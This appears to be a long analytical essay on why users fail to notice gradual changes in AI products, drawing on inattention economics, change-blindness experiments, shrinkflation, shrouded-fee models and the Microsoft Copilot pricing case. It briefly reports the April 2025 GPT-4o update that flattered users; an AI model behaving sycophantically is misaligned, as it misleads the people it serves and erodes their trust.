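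A more careful person would foresee this and check every few years. Such checks are consistent with rational inattention, because the longer she goes without looking, the more may have changed and the more she stands to lose. Ignoring small changes is therefore defensible for people who know that the changes are accumulating, but not for people who judge each change separately or believe that nothing is changing. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that wrong beliefs can do more damage under rational inattention because they also distort what people choose to look at. A customer who assumes that an AI product stays the same sees no reason to check it, and so never finds out that it has changed.

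Buyers can also misjudge rare, large losses because most of them never experience one. Suppose that reviewing an agent's permissions takes half an hour, worth $25, and that skipping the review creates a 1-in-500 chance each year of losing business records worth $50,000. The expected loss is $100, so the review is worthwhile. Yet each year, 499 out of 500 people who skip it will have saved $25 and lost nothing, so skipping it will seem to them to have been the right choice.

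If most of the damage falls on other people, skipping the review can even be rational. If the business would bear only $5,000 of the loss and its customers the rest, its own expected loss is $10, less than the cost of the review. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a similar result for companies with limited liability, which prepare too little for rare disasters because they don't bear the full cost. They see this as a possible justification for the American rule that large financial institutions must plan in advance for their own failure. The difference between private and social losses also gives regulators a reason to monitor changes that users can reasonably ignore, though officials have limited attention too.

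### From prices to autonomy

Users see the benefit of an agent's autonomy almost at once, as finished work and fewer interruptions, but they see the harm only when something goes wrong. If b is the benefit of letting an agent act without approval and c is the expected harm (the chance of each kind of mistake times the damage it would do, summed over all kinds), then the user should hand over control when b is greater than c. An inattentive user does so when b is greater than θ × c, where θ is the fraction of the expected harm that the user takes into account.

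Suppose that turning off approval prompts saves a user $50 worth of time a month but exposes her to mistakes that cost $100 a month on average. With full attention, she would keep the prompts. With a θ of 0.35, she weighs the cost as if it were $35, so she turns them off and is $50 a month worse off on average. She ends up in the same position if the benefit stays at $50 while the average monthly cost, c, rises gradually from $20 to $100 as the agent gains new tools. She was right to turn the prompts off at the start, but she would reconsider only when c passed about $143.

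Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. There is good evidence from shops, beer sales and ticket buying that people give too little weight to costs that are out of view, even ones they know about. There is also evidence that experience reduces this effect without removing it. All of this evidence concerns money, and nearly all of it concerns amounts that people could have looked up or worked out in a few seconds.

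The sales tax is only an analogy, and people may not treat the risks of autonomy the same way. A sales tax is certain, has a known rate and appears on every receipt. Few users could estimate c, so someone who delegates too much may be ignorant of the risk rather than inattentive to it. An ignorant user needs information, while an inattentive one needs a reminder at the right moment. Chetty and colleagues could separate ignorance from inattention by asking shoppers what they knew. A provider could similarly ask users to list what their agent is allowed to do and compare their answers with the actual settings.

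The analogy may also be wrong about the direction of the error. Unlike taxes, AI agents can cause accidents that make the news, such as deleting someone's files. Bordalo and colleagues use prominence to explain why people avoid risk after hurricanes and earthquakes and take more risk as the memory fades. If people react to AI accidents in the same way, θ could be above 1 for a few weeks after a well-known failure and then fall gradually during quiet months, when the agent may be gaining new permissions.

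StubHub's customers also saw the full price at checkout, before they paid. Subscription updates usually have no equivalent step, because the payment renews automatically and new abilities arrive without a new purchase. Permission prompts come closest, but they usually cover one action or one connection, and people may stop reading them. The German result, in which late disclosure cancelled the effect of hiding the surcharge, therefore offers little reassurance about these updates.

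The argument works differently for capability because the overlooked feature can be a benefit instead of a cost. A customer who doesn't notice that a model writes better loses some of the value she is paying for. The improvement becomes a risk when the stronger model keeps a permission she gave to a weaker one. Then c may fall because the agent makes fewer errors, or rise because it attempts more. She would need to look again to find out which, but nothing on her screen has changed to prompt her.

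Providers could replace part of the analogy with evidence by repeating the supermarket experiment. They could show a random half of users a plain list of everything their agent may do, each time they start a task, and count how many users in each half reduce the agent's permissions. To calculate θ, providers would also need to know how many users would reduce permissions if they saw a charge equal to the expected cost of mistakes. The list is easy to make, but the charge is harder to set because it requires estimating how often agents cause harm and how much, and that estimate would be very uncertain for rare accidents.

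## Whether slow change is harder to notice than sudden change

Bordalo and colleagues' salience formula implies that a year of small updates attracts less attention than one large update with the same total effect. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction with photographs, jars of pennies and records of what people say about the weather. The results only partly support it, because people also miss sudden changes that happen while they are looking away. Most updates to an AI product likewise happen between uses.

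### Photographs that change while people watch

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, asked people to find the one thing that changed in a photograph of an ordinary scene. In some pictures an object, such as a chimney, appeared or disappeared, and in others an object changed colour. One group watched the first picture dissolve smoothly into the second over 12 seconds. Another group saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, a grey screen for a quarter of a second, and then the second picture. A third group saw a single picture and guessed what might change. In a preliminary test, nine people saw one picture replace the other with no gap.

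| How the change happened | Found an added or removed object | Found a change of colour |
|---|---|---|
| Instant swap | 97% | 92% |
| Swap behind a grey screen | 57% | 41% |
| Gradual, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| No change shown, guessing only | 16% | 20% |

Viewers of the gradual version missed about a third of the object changes and more than two-thirds of the colour changes, although they knew that something was changing and had no other task. Larger changes were no easier to find than smaller ones. The groups had only 11 to 13 people each, but the difference in detection between instant and gradual changes is too large to be due to chance.

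The comparison with changes interrupted by a grey screen is less clear. Gradual colour changes were harder to find than interrupted ones, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Gradual changes to objects were easier to find than interrupted ones, but that difference could easily have been chance. Simons and colleagues suspect that a half-faded object, such as a chimney, looks odd enough to notice, whereas every intermediate colour looks natural.

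An AI update is more like the grey screen than the other two, because a customer can close the app on Monday and get answers from a different model on Tuesday. If the comparison holds, combining twelve small updates into one large one would not be enough to make users notice, and the provider would also have to show them the change. The comparison is loose, though, because a photograph shows everything at once, while a user sees only the parts of a system they use.

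### When the unusual becomes normal

A person can also see a change and let it pass because it is only slightly worse than the last one. Gino and Bazerman (2009) reported strong evidence of this in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. Their 76 participants decided whether to approve estimates of the money in a jar of pennies, which always held about $10. For one group, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. In the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group approved 24%.

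Whether participants approved an estimate was a poor guide to whether they had noticed a problem with it. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved and faced a $5 penalty for approving a bad one only if a computer checked it, which happened 10% of the time. Approving a bad $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, so a participant who noticed the problem could still expect to gain by approving it.

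A more serious problem is that a direct replication of one representative study did not confirm the original result. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, reported this in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website on which Gino's collaborators describe where the data in their joint papers came from. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reports that Gino took part in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had the raw data. Writers on AI should stop citing the penny jars as proof of a slippery slope.

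Big Think describes a separate experiment on people's own cheating. About 60% of participants cheated for $2.50 a problem after earlier rounds in which they could cheat for less, compared with about 30% of those who had no earlier chance to cheat. This resembles a user relaxing an agent's permissions one at a time. But the first group had also practiced cheating, so the gap may come from habit rather than from the size of the steps.

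Much better evidence comes from tweets about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets about weather in each county and week, and compared the temperature with the local average for that week in 1981–1990. People tweeted about the weather more when it was unusually cold in a cold season or unusually hot in hot, humid conditions. The increase disappeared in counties that had had the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row. They estimate that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier.

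Moore and colleagues tested whether people commented less because they had adapted and no longer minded the weather, by measuring the mood of tweets that did not mention it. Extreme temperatures still worsened mood after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on conditions that still bothered them. They may still have noticed the cold but thought it no longer worth a tweet. When the researchers applied the same moving baseline to a climate projection for this century, 26% of years were still cooler than people would expect, despite large total warming.

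These results suggest how fast memory catches up, which the salience model leaves open. A lag of two to eight calendar years would count against the claim that AI progress escapes notice, because a user who compared today's assistant with the one she had two years ago would find the difference enormous. But the third week of January comes only once a year, so a lag of two to eight years is also a lag of two to eight exposures. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has that many within about a week. If exposures matter more than years, her idea of normal could keep pace with every release.

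The way a trend is presented also affects how much change people perceive. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments with 799 people. The researchers describe the main design in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, published by Springer Nature Research Communities. Some participants saw a graph of winter temperatures in a fictional town, and others saw a record of whether the town's lake froze each year. The researchers matched the strength of the two trends. People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more, by 0.4 standard deviations. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures.

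In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift and agreed more closely on when it happened. The underlying trend was gradual, so the shift was an illusion. The researchers accept that the lake may also have affected people because it meant skating and hockey.

Changes in delegated authority are already yes-or-no, such as whether an assistant can send email. Gains in capability look more like the temperature graph, as a model succeeds at a slightly larger share of tasks each month. A list of what an assistant could do on its own a year ago and can do now might therefore alert people better than a curve of test scores. However, the participants in these experiments saw the whole history, while an AI user normally sees only the current settings.

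### Smaller packages at the same price

Grocery companies run something close to a field experiment when they shrink a package without changing its price. In 2015 the spice company McCormick cut the contents of a black pepper tin from 4 ounces to 3, at first without changing the size of the tin. Chicago Booth Review's *Do Shoppers Notice Shrinkflation?* (2024) reports an analysis of sales records from 35,000 American stores by the economists Ian Meeker and Jakob von Ditfurth, who concluded that almost no buyers noticed. They estimated that McCormick's market share could have fallen by as much as 8% if everyone had noticed, but it barely moved. Some stores stocked both versions on the same shelf for a time, at the same price, and customers there bought slightly more of the smaller one. They presumably missed the difference because it was in the small print.

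*Shrinkflation and Consumer Demand* (Janssen and Kasinger, 2025) shows the pattern well beyond pepper, using American scanner data from 2010 to 2020. In the year after a product shrank, its price per unit of volume was about 12% higher than in the year before, and its sales were about 6% higher. Across all the products in the paper's demand model, a 1% price rise cut sales by about 1.19%, while a 1% reduction in size cut them by 0.56%. The two numbers would match if shoppers cared only about the price per ounce and were fully attentive, so their ratio, 0.47, works like the attention parameter θ in the sales tax studies. For products that had shrunk, the response to size was close to zero.

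Some shoppers may prefer smaller packs, which would make them look inattentive when they aren't. Janssen and Kasinger think this preference matters less for products that people use many times, such as spices and cosmetics, and the response to size was also near zero in most of those product groups. They cite a working paper in which a requirement to display unit prices made little difference to how shoppers responded, so even printing the unit price may not be enough to make shoppers notice a smaller pack.

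All of these were single cuts, some as large as a quarter of the package. Like the grey-screen results, they indicate that people can miss a sudden change if it happens out of view. They do not test whether four small cuts would be harder to spot than one big one.

*How package size changes affect food inflation* shows how watching individual products can miss a large cumulative change. Average package size in its American data fell by 14.6% between 2012 and 2019, almost entirely because new products were smaller than the ones they replaced. AI models are also replaced by new ones. An investigator who checked that each snapshot stayed the same until its retirement would find no change, even as customers moved from one model to the next.

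Buyers can react strongly once they find out. In the five experiments of *Shrinkflation Aversion*, more people thought it unfair to shrink a package than to raise the price by an equivalent amount, mainly because they considered shrinking it deceptive. In 2020, McCormick settled a class action over its half-empty tins for $2.5 million, five years after it reduced the contents.

### Losses, gains and the GPT-4o update

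The photograph results show no sign that people notice losses more readily than gains. If users had that bias, their complaints would reveal when a product got worse but not when it became more powerful. In the gradual condition, Simons and colleagues' viewers found 61% of the objects that appeared and 64% of those that disappeared, a difference well within chance. Grocery shoppers had the opposite bias, responding much more to larger packages than to smaller ones. Janssen and Kasinger attribute this to companies advertising increases in size and hiding reductions. Whether people notice a change may depend less on its direction than on whether somebody points it out.

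The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of users noticing an unannounced change to an AI model. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after users had posted examples of its flattery. OpenAI later said it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. The few users who tried the model before release had seemed to like it, though some expert testers found its manner slightly off. OpenAI promised to announce future changes to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones, and to explain their known limitations.

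Users noticed this change, which was a loss, was sudden, and was easy to see in the tone of ordinary replies. It is unclear from this episode which of these mattered most. The early trial suggests that flattery did not feel like a loss to many of the people who received it. If the same behaviour had developed slowly over a year, far fewer users might have complained. OpenAI's promise would not have prevented capability creep either, because capability creep does not depend on secrecy.

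Gains in capability are probably harder to detect from user complaints than losses are. When a failed task interrupts people's work, they look for a cause, but when a task succeeds for the first time, they only take it as confirmation that the tool is useful. Someone who has stopped giving an agent hard tasks will not see that it can now do them.

Researchers could measure this directly with a blind test that shows regular users two unlabelled answers to their own requests and asks whether the same version wrote both. Some pairs would come from versions a month apart and others from versions a year apart. If users did no better than chance on the one-month pairs but well on the one-year pairs, they would be missing small changes that add up to a large one. A second group should use one version at a time, with weeks in between, because people normally compare a new version with their memory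 of the old one.

Testers should also ask users how much the product has changed. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of noticing each monthly update. Over a year, she has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of noticing at least one, but on average she will notice only 1.2 of the twelve. She could truthfully say that the product has changed and still have little idea how much.

### The case for releasing AI in small steps

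OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues, by contrast, that a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person) is better than a sudden one. A gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and pass regulations while the stakes are fairly low. Under its policy of *iterative deployment*, OpenAI releases each system as it becomes ready, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one.

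The argument for iterative deployment has four premises. The first is that progress is continuous, so today's system is a useful guide to tomorrow's. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that if AGI arrived in one jump, the company would have reason to treat present systems with far more caution than their power seems to justify. The second is that people learn more about AI from using it than from reading forecasts. The third is that mistakes are small enough to repair, and the fourth is that society acts on what it learns before the next step arrives. OpenAI's *Our principles* accepts that this takes time, because society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", and adds that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy.

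The GPT-4o episode supports the second and third premises. Within days, ordinary users found a fault that had not stopped the release, and OpenAI rolled the release back. Staged release can also provide the pauses that the fourth premise needs. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019. *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the initial decision to withhold the model to the older, more cautious view. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting that history. He argued that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each stage.

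The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, disputes the third premise in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It argues that if there is a decent chance of extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it, since they could not learn from the mistake afterwards. This objection would apply even if everybody noticed every update.

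The evidence on slow change bears mainly on the fourth premise. According to *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a critical commentary, OpenAI considers it "an advantage for safety" that models have become more useful steadily, because the world can adapt as they do. Yet OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* expects daily life to feel surprisingly constant despite rapid progress. If so, people will see little in their daily lives to warn them that there is something to adapt to. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* finds that public attention goes to new models while smaller updates stay "largely under the radar".

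Defenders of iterative deployment can answer that people can adapt to gradual change without remembering where it started. A company that fixes each security hole as it appears stays safe without comparing this year's attacks with those of five years ago. They can also point out that a sudden leap in AI might get everyone's attention but leave them no time to respond. Both points are sound, and they make gradual release preferable to building a far stronger system in secret and releasing it all at once.

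But step-by-step repair fails when each step causes a problem too small to be worth fixing and the sum is intolerable, as with the sales tax that rises by one percentage point a year. People in the weather data were in roughly that position, because conditions still lowered their mood but no longer seemed worth mentioning. A person can also adapt to an arrangement that they would have refused if offered it all at once. Somebody has to compare distant points in time to discover this.

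Unaided memory is poorly suited to noticing slow change. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, showed people a 20-second video in which a large central area slowly changed colour, then tested what they remembered of it. People who missed the change had a detailed but short-lived memory of the recent colour and a lasting memory too vague to tell one stage from another, so comparing the two would have told them little. One participant in a pilot for Simons and colleagues' colour experiment avoided the problem by studying the picture at the start and closing her eyes until the end, but this method, which works over 12 seconds, would not work over a year of AI updates.

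Frey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people failed to notice a scene slowly rotating but did notice when it jumped back to the starting view. An AI user could similarly notice how much a system has changed by briefly returning to an old version, if the company still offers it.

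## Why sellers may not draw attention to what changed

Inattention would matter less if providers drew users' attention to what had changed. Economists long had a good argument that sellers would do this unprompted, even when the news was bad.

### Why silence should look suspicious

Suppose ten companies sell similar AI agents, and each knows how often its own agent makes a serious mistake. The best agent makes one on 1% of tasks, the next on 2%, and so on up to 10%. Buyers can't see these rates, but any company can publish its own, truthfully and for free. If all ten kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 5.5%, so the best company would gain by publishing. The silent companies would then average 6%, which gives the company at 2% a reason to publish too. This continues until every company except the worst has published, so buyers can assume that a company that stays silent has the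 worst rate. Economists worked out versions of this argument in the early 1980s. If it holds, competition forces sellers to disclose even when the law doesn't.

The argument holds only if buyers are suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player has private information and decides whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting when information was withheld.

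AI users are probably in a worse position than those players, who at least knew that the other side had something to reveal. A customer who doesn't know that an update happened can't infer anything from the provider's silence about it. She also gets little feedback, because she may never find out what the provider left out.

### The hotel and its add-ons

Competition might still help her, since a rival could win her business by telling her what her current provider leaves out. In 2006, Gabaix and Laibson showed why rivals may not do this in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. A *shrouded attribute* is a product feature or cost that sellers could make plain to buyers but choose not to. One of the paper's examples is printer ink, which cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. Only 3% of owners said they had known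 the cost of printing when they bought their printer. On Hewlett-Packard's website, that cost was more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other fact about the printer.

In their model, competing firms sell a base product, such as a hotel room, and an add-on, such as parking and phone calls. Events happen in this order:

1. Each hotel sets a price for the room and a price for the add-ons, and decides whether to advertise the add-on price. Advertising is free.
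2. Guests choose a hotel. "Sophisticated" guests expect a hidden price to be high and can avoid the add-ons by planning ahead, at a cost of *e* in money or trouble. "Myopic" guests, a fraction α (alpha) of the total, compare room prices only, as if their attention to the add-ons were zero.
3. On arrival everyone sees the add-on price. Guests who made no other arrangements pay it, up to a maximum of *p̄*.

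Hiding the add-on price can last if

α > *e* / *p̄*

Suppose avoiding a hotel's add-ons costs a guest $10, and the most the hotel can charge for them is $20. If it charges $10, all guests will pay, even sophisticated ones, because avoiding the add-ons is no cheaper. If it charges $20, only myopic guests will pay. The higher price brings in an average of $15 per guest if 75% of guests are myopic, but $5 if 25% are. It earns more than the $10 price when over 50% (10/20) of guests are myopic.

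*Shrouded Attributes* (Sarver, 2024), a set of lecture slides, works out what happens in both cases when a room costs $100 to supply, add-ons cost nothing to supply, and competition pushes profits to zero.

| | 75% of guests are myopic | 25% of guests are myopic |
|---|---|---|
| Room price | $85 | $95 |
| Add-on price | $20 | $20 |
| Myopic guests pay | $105 | $115 |
| Sophisticated guests bear, including $10 of trouble | $95 | $105 |
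| An open rival must charge, in total | Under $95 | Under $105 |
| Rival's result, with costs of $100 | Loss | Profit |

In the case with 75% myopic guests, a rival called Transparent advertises that the other hotel's add-ons are overpriced and offers everything for $100. The guests who hear this become sophisticated, but they don't switch. They can book the other hotel's $85 room and avoid the add-ons with $10 worth of effort, for a total of $95. Educating guests therefore makes them less profitable to every hotel, including the one that educated them, which Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing.

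The myopic guests pay for the sophisticated guests' discount. Each myopic guest pays $5 more than the room costs the hotel, and each sophisticated guest pays $15 less, so the hotel breaks even with three myopic guests for every sophisticated one. The sophisticated guests therefore have no reason to complain about the hidden charge, even though they understand it best.

Educating only some of the guests can also make things worse overall. The effort sophisticated guests make to avoid the add-ons is pure waste, since the add-ons cost nothing to provide. This waste averages $2.50 per guest when a quarter of guests are sophisticated and $4 when 40% are, and it disappears only when there are enough sophisticated guests that hiding no longer works.

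When the condition holds, hiding can last, but it doesn't have to. If one hotel's advertising would reach more than a third of the myopic guests in this example, there is a second equilibrium in which all the hotels are open about their prices. Hiding can also end through experience, as in an extension of the model where guests face the same charge repeatedly and learn to avoid it. If both kinds of guest face it four times and the myopic ones pay only twice before they learn, the required share of myopic guests doubles, from 50% to 100%, and the condition cannot hold. Gabaix and Laibson therefore expect each hidden fee to have a life cycle, but they also expect firms to keep inventing new ones. Users of an AI product that changes every few weeks have new things to learn before they have caught up with the old ones.

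### When bad products outlast good ones

In the hotel example, competition hands the hidden profits back to customers through cheap rooms. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, examine markets in which the visible price can't fall far enough for that to happen. Their buyers cannot avoid the hidden charge, and they ignore it unless some firm reveals it, in which case they learn about the charges of every firm. A firm prefers to keep quiet if

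*s* · (*f* + *a* − *c*) ≥ *v* − *u* − *c*

The left side is the seller's profit from silence, where *s* is its market share, *f* the lowest possible visible price, *a* the hidden charge and *c* the cost of serving a customer. The right side is the most it could earn by revealing everything and winning the whole market, where *v* − *u* is how much more buyers value the product than their next best option.

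Suppose a product costs $10 to make and sells for a visible price of $5 plus a hidden charge of $15, so a firm that stays silent about the charge earns $10 per customer. If the product is worth $14 to buyers, a firm that reveals the charges can take the whole market at a profit of $4 per customer. With four equal firms, silence earns each one only $2.50 per buyer in the market, so at least one will reveal the charges. With two firms, it earns each one $5, so neither will. But if the product is worth only $9 to buyers, less than it costs to make, no firm can profit by revealing the charges, however many competitors there are. Hiding is therefore most secure for products that informed buyers would reject.

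A bad product can survive even when a better alternative exists. Informed buyers choose the better one, and competition pushes its price down to cost, so a firm that educated the remaining buyers would only send them to a product that earns no profit. Heidhues and colleagues use this to explain why, after cheap index funds became available, the number of expensive, actively managed investment funds grew from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012. Some economists dispute that the expensive funds are worse. Vanguard, which specialises in cheap funds, does try to educate investors, but in 1999 it spent only $8 million on advertising while managing $442 billion.

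Free chatbots may have a price floor of this kind, because a company that paid people to sign up would attract many who never used the product. It is less clear whether the companies earn anything from a cost that users overlook.

### Loud benefits and quiet exposure

AI companies advertise new abilities loudly, so they don't behave much like hotels that hide the price of parking. This is a serious objection to the idea that sellers gain little by pointing out changes, and the theory supports the objection. Heidhues and colleagues prove that if buyers are unaware of an extra feature worth at least what they will pay for it, some firm will always reveal it. An assistant's new ability to book hotels is such a feature.

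The usual reply is that companies advertise the benefit but say little about the wider access to the user's accounts, reduced human review and greater exposure to error that come with it. Gabaix and Laibson's condition applies to each attribute separately, so the same company can promote one attribute and play down another. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail-triggered tasks save users the trouble of asking but also let a stranger's email start the agent, and only the convenience helps sell the feature.

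But the companies have also disclosed some of the exposure. OpenAI's announcements describe which steps need the user's confirmation, presumably because worried customers want to know. Anthropic published figures on how many of its users stop approving actions one by one, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide weaker review. Still, a research article reaches far fewer people than a launch event, so users have to look for information about the exposure, while they hear about the benefits without looking.

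Whether competition would correct this depends on how well the model's conditions fit AI assistants. Economists have applied the model to banks, printers and investment funds, but no one seems to have tested it on AI assistants.

The comparison with hotels is most doubtful on whether the seller gains from what the customer overlooks. A hotel collects the $20 that a guest overlooks. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the provider gains nothing and may lose a subscriber. The provider can still profit indirectly from wide permissions. An agent that can reach more accounts is more useful and harder to switch away from, and one that runs for longer brings in more money where customers pay by usage. These gains may be large, but they don't grow with the customer's losses the way hotel revenue grows with the add-on price.

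A rival has more reason to educate customers when the seller earns nothing from the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent costs $20 a month to run and sells for $20, and its default permissions lead to mistakes that cost the average customer $10 a month. An informed customer can avoid the mistakes by tightening the settings and answering more prompts, which takes $6 worth of her time. A rival could build in better safeguards for an extra $2. Once she understands the problem, she would pay up to $26 for the safer agent, which costs the rival $22, so the rival can profit by educating her. The first company can't keep her with a discount because it has no hidden revenue to fund one.

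If tightening the settings took only $1 worth of time, she would do that and stay, and the rival could not recover its $2. The rival would then have no reason to warn her, and the first company could stay silent, much as in the hotel model, because the problem is easy to avoid. Both situations seem to occur with real assistants. Disconnecting an email account takes a minute, but approving every command is tedious enough that many people give up. Rivals therefore have more to gain by offering safer ways for assistants to work unattended than by warning people about a connection they can switch off themselves.

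A warning could also hurt the seller that gives it. Gabaix and Laibson point out that people may associate a hidden cost only with the firm that mentions it, or may leave the market. A provider that warned users about the dangers of agents might make its own agent seem more dangerous than its competitors' agents.

There is little sign that informed users benefit at the expense of uninformed ones when what's hidden is a risk. A careful user of a coding agent doesn't pay less because a careless one lost some files. The condition is easier to meet when what's hidden is money, as it was in a recent large legal case about an AI assistant.

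### Copilot in Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Excel and other office software. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia. The annual price of the Personal plan rose 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan rose from A$139 to A$179. A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, took Microsoft to court. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that the company misled about 2.7 million subscribers by suggesting that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

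Subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan, which kept their existing features, without Copilot, at the old price. To find one, a subscriber had to go to her account page, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The ACCC describes a typical customer who bought a year's subscription in April 2024. In January 2025 she got an email about the new AI features and the coming price, and a week before her renewal she got another with the amount of her next payment. Neither email mentioned the Classic plan, and her subscription renewed automatically at A$159.

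Microsoft had advertised both the new capability and the higher price, but not the Classic plan, which let subscribers avoid both. In the hotel model's terms, the most Microsoft could charge for the overlooked item was the A$50 difference between the plans. If finding Classic and switching to it took A$5 worth of a subscriber's time, hiding it would be more profitable as long as more than one subscriber in ten didn't know it existed, ignoring the cost of running Copilot. The A$5 is a guess, but the true figure would have to be many times higher before hiding the plan stopped being more profitable.

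In an apology published on 6 November, ten days after the ACCC's court filing, Microsoft (2025) said it could have been clearer about Classic, the plan without AI. It emailed the affected subscribers and offered to refund the price difference to those who switched to Classic by the end of the year. Subscribers who wanted to keep Copilot didn't have to do anything. The proportion who switched would be a useful measure of how many had stayed because they didn't know about Classic rather than because they liked Copilot, although the refund was also a reason to switch.

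The ACCC welcomed the apology, but its chair said the regulator would still seek penalties and redress in court, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users*. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greater of A$50 million or three times the benefit gained, or 30% of turnover over the period if the court can't determine the benefit.

*Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), by the Australian law firm Maddocks, summarises the defence Microsoft has since filed. The company accepts that the emails and the October blog post did not mention Classic. It argues that the continual delivery of new features is "the essence of a subscription software model", so Copilot was part of what subscribers had signed up for. It describes Classic as a limited, temporary offer to retain subscribers who were about to leave, and says it had no duty to advertise it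 to other subscribers. It also notes that its emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and that a blog post in January 2025 did mention Classic.

Maddocks thinks these arguments will be hard to win. Even if subscribers know that software changes, the court will probably ask what an ordinary person would have understood from emails that seemed to set out a subscriber's choices. The firm also thinks it helps little that subscribers could switch Copilot off from January 2025. The court had not ruled when Maddocks wrote in July 2026, and no later decision has been found.

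Regulators elsewhere have also acted. In June, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had given customers the information in fragments and moved them by default to a more expensive plan. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation on 27 July. On its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA says it plans to gather evidence until December and stresses that it has made no finding. Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* calls the case one of the first to deal directly with AI rollouts under British consumer law.

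*UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Microsoft added Copilot to existing British subscriptions for free and raised the price only at renewal, as it had in Australia. A yearly Personal plan with Copilot costs £84.99, compared with £59.99 for Classic. Subscribers had little reason to object to a free feature when it arrived, and by the time they had to pay for it, it was already part of the product. But Microsoft's January 2025 announcement, which covered most of its 84 million consumer subscribers, did say that existing customers could move to Classic, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*. The CMA is asking whether the messages people received before renewal were as clear.

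The case is good evidence that an AI company can promote a new capability to millions of people and still leave out a fact that many of them would have wanted to know. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. The ACCC's chair says there are few substitutes for the Microsoft bundle, so the case can't show that competition fails to expose hidden options. Subscribers who found Classic kept their old price, but nothing suggests that those who paid for Copilot were subsidising them. The stakes were also lower, since overlooking a charge of A$50 a year matters less than overlooking an agent's access to your bank account.

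Customers exposed the hidden plan. The ACCC credits consumer reports and discussion on forums such as Reddit, and says people who had started to cancel were critical in alerting it to Classic. A user can find a cheaper plan by clicking through a menu and can tell others where to look, but would find it much harder to discover that a filter had become more permissive.

### Innocent reasons for saying little

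Providers may also have innocent reasons for keeping quiet. Engineers may fix a fault within hours of finding it, before anyone has time to write an explanation. Announcing exactly which trick a new filter blocks also reveals to attackers what still works on products without the fix. And sometimes the provider doesn't know there is anything to announce, as when OpenAI expected the effect of its GPT-4o update to be too subtle to mention.

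Notices also have drawbacks, mostly for the people who read them. A customer who received a message about every change to a busy product would soon stop opening them and miss the one about payments. Gabaix and Laibson see the same difficulty in banking, where an account can carry thousands of different fees and no single figure summarizes them the way the cost of ink per page does for a printer. They doubt that anyone yet knows how to force a company to be transparent.

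If companies leave things out because of haste or the effort of writing, they should omit good news about as often as bad news. A company that profits from its customers' ignorance will instead announce the benefit promptly and leave out the drawback or the way to avoid it, often in the same message. By that test, haste and effort can't explain the Copilot emails. Microsoft had already written to every affected subscriber twice, and could have included the missing information by adding one sentence.

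A researcher could adapt the click count that Gabaix and Laibson used on printers to AI assistants, comparing the number of steps needed to give an agent a new permission with the number needed to find and remove it later. If granting it takes one tap on a banner and removing it means searching through four menus, neither haste nor security explains the difference. Poor design might explain it, so it would help to repeat the count after users had complained, to see whether the gap remains. Security is a better excuse for a late or vague notice than for no notice, since a provider can report that it changed a filter on a certain date without revealing how the filter works.

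## What outsiders can find out about an update

When a provider omits information about an update, customers can look for it themselves or rely on researchers and regulators to do so. All of them are limited to what the provider publishes and what they can measure from outside. People can miss a change because the information doesn't exist, doesn't reach them, or arrives in a form they can't use.

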